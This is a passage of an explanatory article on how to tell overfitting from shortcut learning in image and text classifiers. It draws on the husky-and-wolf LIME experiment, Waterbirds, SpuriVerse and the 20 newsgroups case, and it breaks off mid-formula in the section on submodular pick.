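# Telling poor generalisation from systematic bias in a black-box classifier

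## What an accuracy figure measures, and what it leaves out

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "wolf" or "husky" for a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. To build one, developers usually collect examples with the correct answers (the labels), and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs mostly match the labels. They rarely write the rules by hand. The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right. Medical studies often report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

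Most modern classifiers are too large for anyone to work out the rule they follow by inspecting them. A *black-box classifier* is one that people judge only by its inputs and outputs. This is weak evidence of the rule it follows, because two classifiers can agree on nearly every test example and still follow different rules. One may have learned what the task is about, while the other relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in the collected data, such as snow in the background of wolf photos. The difference tends to show up later, when accuracy drops on new inputs and someone has to explain why. Identifying the correct cause matters because the remedies have little in common.

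### What a test set estimates

A program can store the answers to its training examples, so its accuracy on them proves very little. Developers therefore hold some examples back, train the classifier on the rest, and score it on those they held back. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this split as the simple trick on which the whole field depends.

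Held-out examples from the same source as the training data form a *matched test set* (also called an "internal" or "i.i.d." test set, for independent and identically distributed). Accuracy on this set estimates only the accuracy that the classifier would reach on an endless supply of fresh examples from that source. The estimate can be quite precise. If the classifier gets 95% of 1,000 test photos right, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. But the estimate assumes that the test examples are new. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, lists duplicate records on both sides of the split as a recognised form of leakage. With enough duplicates, memorising the training data also raises test accuracy.

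Even a clean random split copies every regularity of the source into the test set, including accidental ones. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that this keeps scores high through model selection and final evaluation, and so overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. Measuring performance elsewhere requires a *shifted test set*, which has examples from a different source or with different correlations (the literature calls it "external" or "out-of-distribution"). A *generalisation gap* is the fall in performance from one set of data to another. The term means little unless both sets are named, because a gap between training data and a matched test set has different causes from a gap between a matched test set and a shifted one.

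### Four kinds of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. In its toy example, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had been classifying the pictures by position.

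The widest class in their taxonomy holds every possible rule, including useless ones. The rule "star if there is a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, because moons also have white pixels. Other rules fit the training pictures but fail on a matched test set, which is called *overfitting*. The classifier has learned details of the training examples that do not hold even for new examples from the same source. A narrower class of rules also passes the matched test. The toy task has at least three such rules, which use shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Shape is the intended rule, because people who see the pictures take "star" and "moon" to mean shapes. Only this rule still works when the stars and moons change position or size.

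The rules about position and pixel count are shortcuts. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A shortcut works on matched data and fails where the cue no longer accompanies the label, so no score on matched data can distinguish it from the intended rule. Shifted data can reveal the difference, but each shifted test exposes only the shortcuts it breaks. For example, pictures with random sizes would make the pixel-count rule fail but would not affect the position rule.

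Nothing in the training pictures makes shape, rather than position, the "intended" cue, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice is in the eye of the beholder. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, makes the same point with birds. A pond in the background is a spurious cue if the task is to recognise waterbirds by their features, but it is the relevant evidence if the task is to classify them by habitat. The survey also separates cues by origin. Waterbirds spend their time near water, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. Better sampling would remove the signature, but even a perfectly representative sample would still show waterbirds near water.

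Some attempts to define spurious features don't rely on anyone's intentions. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must add information about the label beyond what the core part gives, but it must add none once the model is in use. Under this definition, snow would not count as spurious when the wolf is in plain view, because it adds nothing to a clear look at the wolf, yet a network may still use it. The definition fits better when the animal is blurred or half-hidden. Models are also more likely to learn shortcuts in those conditions, since they tend to do so when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

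### Three reasons for a fall in accuracy

Bias in the form of a shortcut is itself a cause of poor generalisation, so there is no good answer to whether a disappointing result reflects one or the other. It is more useful to ask what caused the particular fall in accuracy.

Overfitting lowers accuracy on a matched test set, one drawn from the same source as the training data. If a classifier gets 100% of its training photos right but only 70% of new photos from the same source, a new environment isn't needed to explain the drop. A classifier that relies on a shortcut still scores well on the matched test set, but its accuracy falls on shifted data, where the cue no longer predicts the label. A classifier that uses a genuine signal can show much the same pattern if the signal transfers badly, either because the new cases are harder or because the labels mean something different there.

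*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, includes an example in which the test cases may be harder than the training cases. The task is to find wheat heads in photographs of fields, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to detect, so even a detector trained entirely on the test region might score lower there than a European detector scores in Europe. To control for this, *WILDS* compares two detectors on the same test images, one trained on the standard training set and the other on a mixture that included images from the test region. The first scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%. Harder fields cannot explain this 13.7-point gap, which is if anything too small, since the second detector had to fit both regions at once. But the gap could come from a spurious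 cue, such as soil colour, or from wheat varieties missing from the first detector's training images, and the scores cannot distinguish between the two.

For labels that change their meaning, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on West Virginia, it reached 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. Their method compares the model's error rates on three populations: West Virginia, Maryland, and a "shared" population that gives most weight to the kinds of people common in both states. The rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

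- error on the shared population minus error on West Virginia's, both with West Virginia's outcomes. This is large if Maryland has more of the people whom the model already found hard.
- error on the shared population with Maryland's outcomes minus error on it with West Virginia's. This is large if people with the same recorded features have different chances of a job in the two states.
- error on Maryland's population minus error on the shared one, both with Maryland's outcomes. This is large if Maryland has kinds of people whom the model rarely or never saw.

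The intermediate quantities cancel, so the sum equals the rise in error. The researchers find the shared population by training a second classifier to guess which state a record comes from, then giving the most weight to records it cannot place. If the middle term is large, reweighting the old data will probably not help, and new labels from Maryland or new variables are needed.

Real data often mix the causes. The CounterAnimals dataset contains photos of animals in usual and unusual surroundings (*SwordBench* (2026) mentions polar bears on grass), and models do worse on the unusual ones. Dependence on the background may explain part of this gap but not all of it, because a gap remained when *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replaced the background with plain grey and cropped to the animal. Perhaps photos of animals in unusual places are also harder to classify for other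 reasons.

### The word "bias"

*Systematic bias* here means errors we can predict from some attribute other than the correct label. A shortcut is one cause. For example, if a classifier identifies wolves by the snow in the background, we can predict that it will misclassify a wolf standing on grass.

Statisticians use "bias" differently. If the same kind of model is trained many times on fresh samples from one source, bias is the error that remains in the average of those models, and variance is how widely the models scatter around that average. Overfitting is mostly a problem of variance. A snow-based rule hardly varies from sample to sample and makes few errors on data from the same source, so someone following the textbook advice about trading bias against variance can miss it completely.

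In public debate, "bias" usually means unfair treatment, which only partly overlaps with systematic bias in the sense above. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon, trained on past human decisions, that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the names of all-women colleges still revealed gender. They think some unfairness works like this and some does not. A bias towards snow is systematic but treats nobody unfairly. Errors that fall mostly on one combination of skin type and gender are also systematic bias, whatever produced them.

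### Counting errors by group

*Group accuracy* is accuracy computed separately for each combination of label and attribute, such as wolves without snow. Ordinary accuracy is a weighted average of group accuracies:

accuracy = sum over all groups of (the group's share of the examples) × (accuracy in the group)

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that average accuracy shows little about the differences between groups. If a group makes up 2.5% of the examples, misclassifying the whole group lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

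An invented example makes this concrete (the animals come from a real experiment of 2016, the numbers do not). A matched test set has 1,000 photos, 500 of wolves and 500 of huskies. Snow lies behind 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies. Classifier A outputs "wolf" whenever there is snow. Classifier B goes by the animal and is right 95% of the time in every group. Classifier C has memorised its training photos, so it scores 100% on those and 70% on the test, let us suppose equally in every group. The expected numbers of errors are these:

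| Group | Photos | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, snow | 475 | 0 | 23.75 | 142.5 |
| Wolf, no snow | 25 | 25 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| Husky, snow | 25 | 25 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| Husky, no snow | 475 | 0 | 23.75 | 142.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 300 |

The gap between C's training and test scores distinguishes it from A and B. A and B both score 95%, and the AUC doesn't help separate them, since A's is also 0.95 (with ties counted as half). They differ in which photos they get wrong. A's 50 errors are exactly the 50 photos in which the animal and background do not go together, while two or three of B's errors are among those photos.

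If the photos came from somewhere else, where snow is independent of the animal, A's accuracy would drop to 50% and B's would stay at 95%. A's accuracy is the share of photos in which the background matches the animal, so it can take any value. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes models that over-rely on shortcuts as no better than guessing where the correlation is absent or reversed. Because A relies only on the background, reversal would make it much worse than guessing. With 5% of wolves and 95% of huskies on snow, it would score 5%.

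For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, to measure accuracy on the rare groups properly. They then computed average test accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. A standard network got every training picture right and averaged 97.3% on the test set, but its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. If that is also the worst group, as one would expect, its errors lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

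A shortcut alone doesn't explain the 60%, since it would have scored zero on the exceptions. The network also got every exception in its training set right, so it probably combined a shortcut with overfitting. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how this happens. The cue lets the network fit most examples early and confidently, after which those examples do little to push it towards the core features (here, the bird itself). The network then overfits to the few examples on which the cue fails.

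Further experiments by Sagawa and colleagues fit this account. They tried two standard remedies for overfitting, a heavy penalty on large weights and a very short training run. Accuracy in the worst group fell to 21.3% with the penalty and 6.7% with the short run, while average accuracy stayed high, at 95.7% and 93.8%. The network no longer had to fit every exception, so it relied almost entirely on the background. The penalty helped only when the researchers also gave the training procedure the group labels and had it minimise the error of the worst group, which raised accuracy there to 84.6%. Someone who misdiagnosed this network's problem as plain overfitting would therefore have made the shortcut worse, and the average would still have looked fine.

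### Why more of the same data leaves a shortcut in place

A classifier overfits when it relies on coincidences in its training data. In a hundred training photos, the wolves may happen to face left more often than the huskies, and a flexible enough program will use that difference to tell them apart. The next hundred photos will have a different chance pattern. As the collection grows, these coincidences fade, and a classifier like C has to use a more reliable difference.

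The link between wolves and snow is systematic, so collecting more photos from the same source won't remove it. If 95% of the source's wolves are on snow, a thousand times as many photos will show 95% again, with a smaller margin of error. The extra photos would further support the rule used by a classifier like A. Geirhos and colleagues observe that opportunities for shortcuts persist even when datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

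More data also bring more exceptions in absolute terms, which should reduce overfitting within the rare group, since a network may be able to memorise 56 waterbirds on land but not 56,000. It is less clear how much this helps. The same experiments included a task with 162,770 celebrity photos, in which the network had to recognise blond hair and the rare group was blond men. That group had 1,387 training examples, about 25 times as many as the waterbirds on land. Average test accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the extra examples were plainly not enough to bring accuracy on the rare group close to the average.

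Much larger training sets have not solved the problem either. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, on the Waterbirds pictures. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds against water and 70.1% against land. A competing model trained on 12 million pairs was less sensitive to the background, so the amount of data is unlikely to have been the main factor. A classifier relies less on a cue when its training data includes more examples where the cue fails, such as wolves photographed in summer.

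### Knowing which cue to count by

The table of errors separates A from B only because somebody thought of snow and recorded it for every photo. If we sorted the same 1,000 photos by camera model or time of day, both classifiers would show 5% errors in every group, unless those features happened to correlate with snow. The hard part is knowing which cue to sort by. Once the cue is known, counting errors is enough to tell the classifiers apart, provided there are enough exceptions to count. Delzer and Bender found that having few examples from minority groups made even the choice between models unreliable.

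More elaborate accounting has the same problem. Suppose again that snow becomes independent of the animal, with half of all photos on snow, so that A's error rises from 5% to 50%, and that an investigator applies Cai and colleagues' three-part sum. If the investigator describes each photo by its animal and background together, the labels keep their meaning, since a wolf on grass is still a wolf, and all 45 points count as a change in the mix of photos. If the description covers only the background, the mix has not changed, since half the photos had snow before and half have it now. But snow used to go with "wolf" 95% of the time and now does so half the time, so all 45 points move to the middle term. The method allows either description, so the investigator has to choose. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a related method that searches for subgroups in which performance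 has fallen badly, but it also explains the fall through candidate variables, and a domain expert has to set the smallest subgroup and the smallest fall worth reporting.

One easy way to find candidate cues is to train a model only on information that should be useless for the task. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* does this by training classifiers on the metadata of news articles alone. If such a model scores well, the collection contains a cue, though a given classifier may not use it. *UNMASK* (2026) starts from every attribute that shifts the odds of a label in the training data, and stresses that a trained model may rely on only a few of them.

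An *explanation method* starts from the classifier and reports which parts of an input, which concepts or which training examples the output depended on. A common form is the *attribution map*, which scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output and is often drawn as a heat map over the picture. The map can highlight the snow behind a wolf even if nobody suspected the snow beforehand, but a person still has to judge whether snow is irrelevant and whether the highlighting means what it seems to mean. Once someone suspects a cue, they can run an *intervention test*, which changes only that cue in an input and measures how the output changes. Replacing the snow with grass while leaving the wolf unchanged switches A's output to "husky" but rarely changes B's.

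## The husky and wolf classifier that detected snow

The wolves and huskies in the invented example come from a real experiment, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) described in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the LIME explanation method. They picked 20 training photos by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran each photo through Inception, an image network already trained by Google, and took the output of its first max-pooling layer, which is one of its earliest layers. They then trained a logistic regression on this output. A logistic regression is a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The early layers of a network like Inception respond mostly to colours and edges at particular places in the picture, so their output gives a weighted sum plenty of information for detecting pale ground but little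 for recognising a muzzle.

On 60 further photos, the classifier's output was "wolf" if there was snow, or any light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The animal's colour, pose and position made no difference. Only photos that break the usual pairing of animal and background, such as a husky on snow, can establish this, and Ribeiro and colleagues report neither how many of the 60 did so nor the classifier's accuracy. In the same paper's experiment with newsgroup posts, they had a drop in accuracy to explain, but here they had only a decision rule, which they wanted other people to find.

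They also knew the rule beforehand. "We trained this bad classifier intentionally", they write, to test whether people could detect the flaw. Later versions of the story often leave this out. A news item from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) about a talk by Singh describes a classifier that one of his students built in a few hours and that "seemed to work—at first" but was only detecting snow. Grimes, Church and colleagues (2020) write in *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* that the classifier did extremely well on its training data but "performed poorly when used in practice", although the original paper reports no practical use.

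LIME's inventors tested it on a flaw they had planted themselves, not, as in the accidental version of the story, on one that had fooled the people who built the classifier. The flaw they chose was a reliance on snow, which fills a clear region of the photo and which anybody can name. This makes the experiment a good demonstration, but weaker evidence of how well LIME finds flaws that nobody planted.

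### How LIME scores the parts of a photo

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one output at a time, and it works with any classifier because it only needs to run the classifier on new inputs. For a photo, the procedure is as follows:

1. A segmentation program divides the photo into segments (also called super-pixels), which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
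2. LIME makes many copies of the photo and covers a random selection of segments in each. For every copy *z*, a list of ones and zeros *z′* records which segments are still visible (1) and which are not (0).
3. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the output *f*(*z*), such as the probability of "wolf".
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original photo, so that a copy with one segment missing counts for more than a copy with most of them missing.
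5. It fits a linear model that predicts the output from the visible segments. The model has one weight per segment, and these weights are the explanation.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) gives 1,000 copies as typical for one explanation. LIME chooses the covered segments at random, so two runs on the same photo can give slightly different weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of a photo *x* as the solution to a minimisation problem:

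ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here G is a set of simple models, L measures how badly the simple model g imitates the classifier f in the neighbourhood of x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear models, g(z′) = w · z′, they use a weighted squared error:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all the altered copies. D is a distance between a copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. Ω limits an explanation to at most K segments, because it is zero if no more than K segments have a non-zero weight and infinite otherwise. Solving this exactly would take too much computation, so LIME selects K segments with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits those K weights by least squares.

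A toy example shows what the weights mean. Suppose a photo has three segments, which contain snow, a wolf and some trees. The "wolf" output is 0.9 whenever the snow is present and 0.2 whenever it is missing, regardless of the other segments. Keeping or removing each segment gives eight possible copies, four with an output of 0.9 and four with 0.2. A linear model reproduces all eight outputs exactly if it has a constant of 0.2, a weight of 0.7 for the snow and weights of zero for the wolf and the trees. (The formula above has no constant term, but the fit needs one here.) The weight of 0.7 is the predicted fall in the output when the snow is removed. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post about the method, uses weights in this way, subtracting them from the original probability to predict the output without those parts.

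The forecast goes wrong when one segment can substitute for another. Suppose the segmentation program had cut the snow into a left and a right half, and the output stayed at 0.9 as long as either half was visible. If all copies count equally, each half gets a weight of 0.35. If copies close to the original count for more, both weights are even lower, because covering one half alone changes nothing. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, found this problem in a husky photo that a network classified as "Eskimo dog". LIME gave the two most important segments weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first segment visible, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was 77%. Uncovering the second should have added about 30 percentage points, but it added 4.

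LIME also cannot highlight something that is missing from the photo. *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (van Busschbach, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, repeated the husky experiment with new photos. The explanations for wolves on snow highlighted the snow, as expected. For a husky on bare ground, every segment had a weight of zero. The classifier chose "husky" because there was no snow, and covering segments with grey patches never added any, so the output stayed the same.

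### What 27 students made of the explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's explanations on 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first showed the students ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students had to say whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photos with the explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers independently, and the majority decided whether a student had identified snow or the background as a possible cue.

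| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Although the sample is small, chance is not a plausible explanation for the second row. Between 13 and 15 students must have started to mention snow, and at most 2 stopped. If changes in either direction were equally likely, even a 15 to 2 split would come up only about once in 400 times. The evidence for a fall in trust is weaker. Seven students may have lost trust and none gained it, or ten may have lost it and three gained it. Splits this uneven would arise by chance about 2% and 9% of the time, respectively.

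A bigger worry is that the explanations were not the only thing that changed between the two rounds. The students spent longer with the same ten photos, and hearing the same questions again may have made them think their first answers had missed something. The study had no control group that looked at the photos twice without explanations, which would have shown how much this mattered. The two mistakes also made the cue easy to spot, because snow matched the output in all ten photos and the animal matched it in only eight. Twelve students had already named snow, among other guesses, from the photos alone.

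Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a version of the experiment that avoids most of these problems. They trained a similarly biased classifier and assigned 242 people to eight groups. Everyone studied 15 photos together with the classifier's outputs, in three rounds of five. After each round they had to predict the outputs for seven new photos, this time without explanations. Colin and colleagues arranged for half of the classifier's outputs to be wrong, so a person who only recognised the animals would score about 50%.

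One group studied the photos without explanations. Another saw maps of what stands out to the human eye, which were unrelated to the classifier and tested whether any extra picture would make people pay more attention. The remaining groups saw maps from six real explanation methods. In the third round, people without explanations predicted 62.9% of the outputs correctly, and people with the irrelevant maps 61.4%. The best group, which saw Grad-CAM maps, reached 84.1%. Across the whole experiment, three of the six methods were significantly better than no explanation. LIME was not among the six, but one of the three successful methods, Occlusion, also covers parts of the photo and measures the change in output, and its group reached 78.1%. LIME's explanations therefore probably did help the students in 2016, and asking twice probably doesn't account for all of the rise.

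Attribution maps may not help much beyond cues like snow. In the same study, Colin and colleagues used photos of kit foxes and red foxes that a standard network often confused, and none of the six methods improved people's predictions. They suspect this is because an attribution map shows which part of the picture matters, but not what about it matters. If the map highlights a patch of snow, the relevant feature is probably just the snow, but if it highlights a fox's ear, the feature could be the ear's shape, colour or size.

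### Covered snow that still looks like snow

An image classifier needs a complete picture as input, so LIME has to replace a segment rather than remove it. Sokol and Flach object to LIME filling each covered segment with that segment's own average colour, which for snow is off-white. In the toy case, covering the snow this way might lower the "wolf" output only from 0.9 to 0.85. The snow would then get a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.7, and readers of the explanation would conclude that snow hardly mattered.

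They demonstrated the problem on their husky photo, using Inception v3, a later version of Google's network. The probability of "Eskimo dog" was 83% for the whole photo. When they covered every segment but one with average colours, it was still 77%, which they attribute to edges that remain visible between differently coloured patches. When they used black instead, "Eskimo dog" fell to 9% and the top answer became "Siberian husky", at 59%. Because the filler has such a large effect, they doubt that snow was as important as it appeared in the 2016 explanation.

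Their objection is a good reason to distrust a LIME explanation in which snow has no weight, but less of a reason to doubt one in which snow has a large weight, because a filler that resembles snow would hide the cue rather than create a false one. It is unclear which filler Ribeiro and colleagues used. Their 2016 paper describes covered segments as "grayed out", but *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020), a companion paper to *LIMEtree*, cites it for the average colour, which Lindl and colleagues give as the software's default. When van Busschbach changed his filler from grey to black, the highest weights moved to a somewhat different part of the photo, but he could still make out the dependence on snow.

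Sokol and Flach also did not test the snow classifier itself. Their network was a general one trained on ordinary photos, so there is no particular reason for it to depend on snow as a classifier trained on those 20 photos would. Ribeiro and colleagues did not need LIME for their diagnosis, because they had selected the training photos and had seen the outputs match the presence of snow in 60 others.

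A better filler might solve the problem for some cues. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fillers, including black, the average colour of the whole photo and the average colour of neighbouring segments, on a photo that a network had classified as "band-aid". LIME didn't rank the plaster as the most important segment with any of the eight, but it did when they filled the gaps with an inpainting model, a network that generates plausible content for a missing part of a picture. They also found it useful to widen each gap by a few pixels. Without this, the inpainting model restored all three rose hips in one photo from traces of the fruit at the edges of the gap.

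Snow would probably cause trouble here as well, because the most plausible content for a gap surrounded by snow is more snow. For a cue that takes up most of the background, it seems safer to intervene directly by replacing the whole background at once.

### Twenty photos or twenty thousand

The classifier had only 20 training photos, so a shortage of data might explain its faults. Ribeiro and colleagues published no scores that could settle the question, but van Busschbach's replication gives some idea of what happens with so few photos. He trained a logistic regression on ten photos of wolves with snow and ten of huskies without it, using the raw colour values of 128 by 128 pixel images, or 49,152 numbers per photo. With so many inputs and only 20 examples, a logistic regression can fit almost any assignment of labels.

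He then tested it on ten new photos with the same pattern of snow, and it got seven right. A perfect snow detector would have got all ten, but a score of seven is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere between about 35% and 93%, so the score alone is poor evidence of overfitting. The explanations are more informative, because for one wolf photo LIME gave a high weight to the wolf's brown leg as well as to the snow. Van Busschbach checked his photos and found that most of the wolf pictures had a piece of brown wolf in about that spot. This looks like a coincidence among a handful of photos, and relying on it is overfitting.

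More photos would not fix the reliance on snow. Suppose someone collected 20,000 photos by the 2016 rule, with snow behind every wolf and no husky. The coincidence of the brown leg would disappear, and accuracy on a matched test set would probably rise to nearly 100%, but the classifier would still label a husky on snow as a wolf. A more powerful network might also learn something about muzzles and ears, which differ between the two classes, but relying on snow instead would not cause an error on any training photo.

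A very small sample can make a strong correlation look perfect, and more data from the same source can correct that. In the invented example of the previous section, 5% of the photos were exceptions. A random sample of 20 photos from that source would have a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of containing no exceptions, and so no evidence that snow can mislead. A sample of 20,000 would include about 1,000 exceptions. More such data could not have helped in the 2016 experiment, where the correlation was perfect by design. If snow were equally common behind wolves and huskies, and present in half of all photos, a random draw of ten wolves and ten huskies would produce such a set by chance, with snow behind every wolf and no husky, about once in a million times.

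The evidence therefore suggests that the 2016 classifier relied on a shortcut. It may also have overfitted, but fixing that would not have corrected the main fault.

### Context cues in vision-language models

Current image systems train on much more varied data than the husky and wolf classifier did. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, learn from enormous collections in which wolves presumably appear on all kinds of ground. Context can still mislead these models, though it is hard to measure how often. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases by starting from a model's mistakes, so they did not have to guess the cues in advance.

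Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then had GPT-4o review its mistakes, and it picked out 1,717 that a misleading cue might explain. Human annotators agreed in 194 cases. In one example, the correct answer to a question about the weather is "sunny", but a person in the picture is holding an umbrella, which may lead a model to answer "rainy". For each case, they used an image generator to make ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the case if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the cue. This left 124 cases, on which they tested 15 models. The table gives the results for four of them. "Ordinary questions" are a random selection from the same sources.

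| Model | Original pictures with the cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

On the original pictures, all 15 models did worse than random guessing, but this makes them look worse than they are. Yang and colleagues selected these questions because GPT-4o had got them wrong, so its low score was almost guaranteed, and other models probably share many of its weaknesses. The generated pictures are a fairer test, but selection affects them too. With ten pictures of each kind, a model that is right half the time with or without the cue would show a drop of at least 30 points by luck about 13% of the time, and each case had three models in which such a drop could appear.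 The ordinary questions may also be easier. Comparing generated pictures with and without the cue would isolate its effect better.

Only some of the 124 cases resemble snow behind a wolf. The largest category, at 37%, consists of questions about something small or marginal in a picture dominated by a more prominent object. Another third, which are closer to the wolf case, involve objects that usually appear together, such as a model answering that a person is skiing when they are only walking with ski poles. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so these scores may not hold for the models of late 2026.

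Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the problem. When they warned GPT-4o about misleading features and asked it to list them before answering, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Further training had a larger effect. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, on generated pictures with misleading cues and tested it on cues absent from the training set. Its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%.

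They take this fall as a sign that part of models' usual performance comes from shortcuts. That may be right, since context often indicates what a picture shows. But in the pictures used for the extra training, the cue always suggested the wrong answer, so the model may have learned a new shortcut of avoiding the most obvious answer. When they mixed ordinary questions into the training set, accuracy recovered to 74.5% on ordinary questions and dropped to 64.8% on the misleading pictures.

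## Newsgroup posts, where the more accurate classifier was the worse one

Ribeiro and colleagues planted the flaw in their husky and wolf classifier, but the same paper describes another classifier with an unintended flaw. They trained a support vector machine (a common type of classifier) to tell "Christianity" posts from "Atheism" posts by the words in each post. The posts came from two classes of 20 newsgroups, a collection from twenty Usenet discussion groups that researchers have long used to compare text classifiers. The classifier got 94.0% of the matched test set right.

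They then collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity as a shifted test set. On these 1,638 pages the classifier scored 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. For comparison, they trained the same type of classifier on the posts after removing by hand many words that would not help with other texts.

| Classifier | Newsgroup posts (matched) | Web pages (shifted) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
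| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% | 36.7 points |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% | 19.6 points |

Anyone who went by accuracy on the matched test set would have picked the original classifier, which was 11.7 percentage points less accurate on the web pages.

LIME, which estimates each word's contribution by deleting words at random, gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" is part of the header above the message. It occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The matched test set could not reveal the classifier's reliance on this word because it has the same pattern. According to the blog post *LIME*, "Posting" occurs in almost 20% of the test posts, only two of which are in "Christianity".

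The blog post also describes a small intervention test on a different classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), which scored 92.4% on the same task. Removing "Host" and "NNTP" from one post lowered the probability of "Atheism" from 0.57 to about 0.31, as LIME had predicted. This switched the output to "Christianity", although the post's religious content had not changed.

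The word "Posting" alone can't account for a score of 94.0%, because it is missing from about 80% of the test posts and the classifier must have got at least 92% of those right. Other header words probably helped. People's names probably did too, since a classifier trained without the headers picked up the names of prolific posters instead. Relying on names is a shortcut rather than overfitting if the same people also wrote posts in the matched test set, as prolific posters presumably did.

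Overfitting in the strict sense cannot explain the fall to 57.3%, since the classifier did well on new posts from the same source. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in more than their headers, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with shortcuts. But both classifiers were tested on the same pages, so the cleaned one did 11.7 points better because the words had been removed. The cleaned classifier's own gap of 19.6 points remains unexplained. Leftover names and header words may have caused it, or people may write about religion differently on web pages.

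Reading a classifier's mistakes is a poor way to find a cue like this, because on matched data the cue mostly leads to correct answers. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the newsgroups data and did not notice the data's serious problems.

### Choosing which explanations to show

A thousand LIME explanations are too many to read, and a random handful may repeat the same few words. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore devised *submodular pick*, which selects a few posts whose explanations together cover as many of the important words as possible.

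It starts by running LIME on every post. If W_ij is the size of the weight that word j has in the explanation of post i (ignoring its sign), the importance of the word is

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

and the coverage of a set of posts V is

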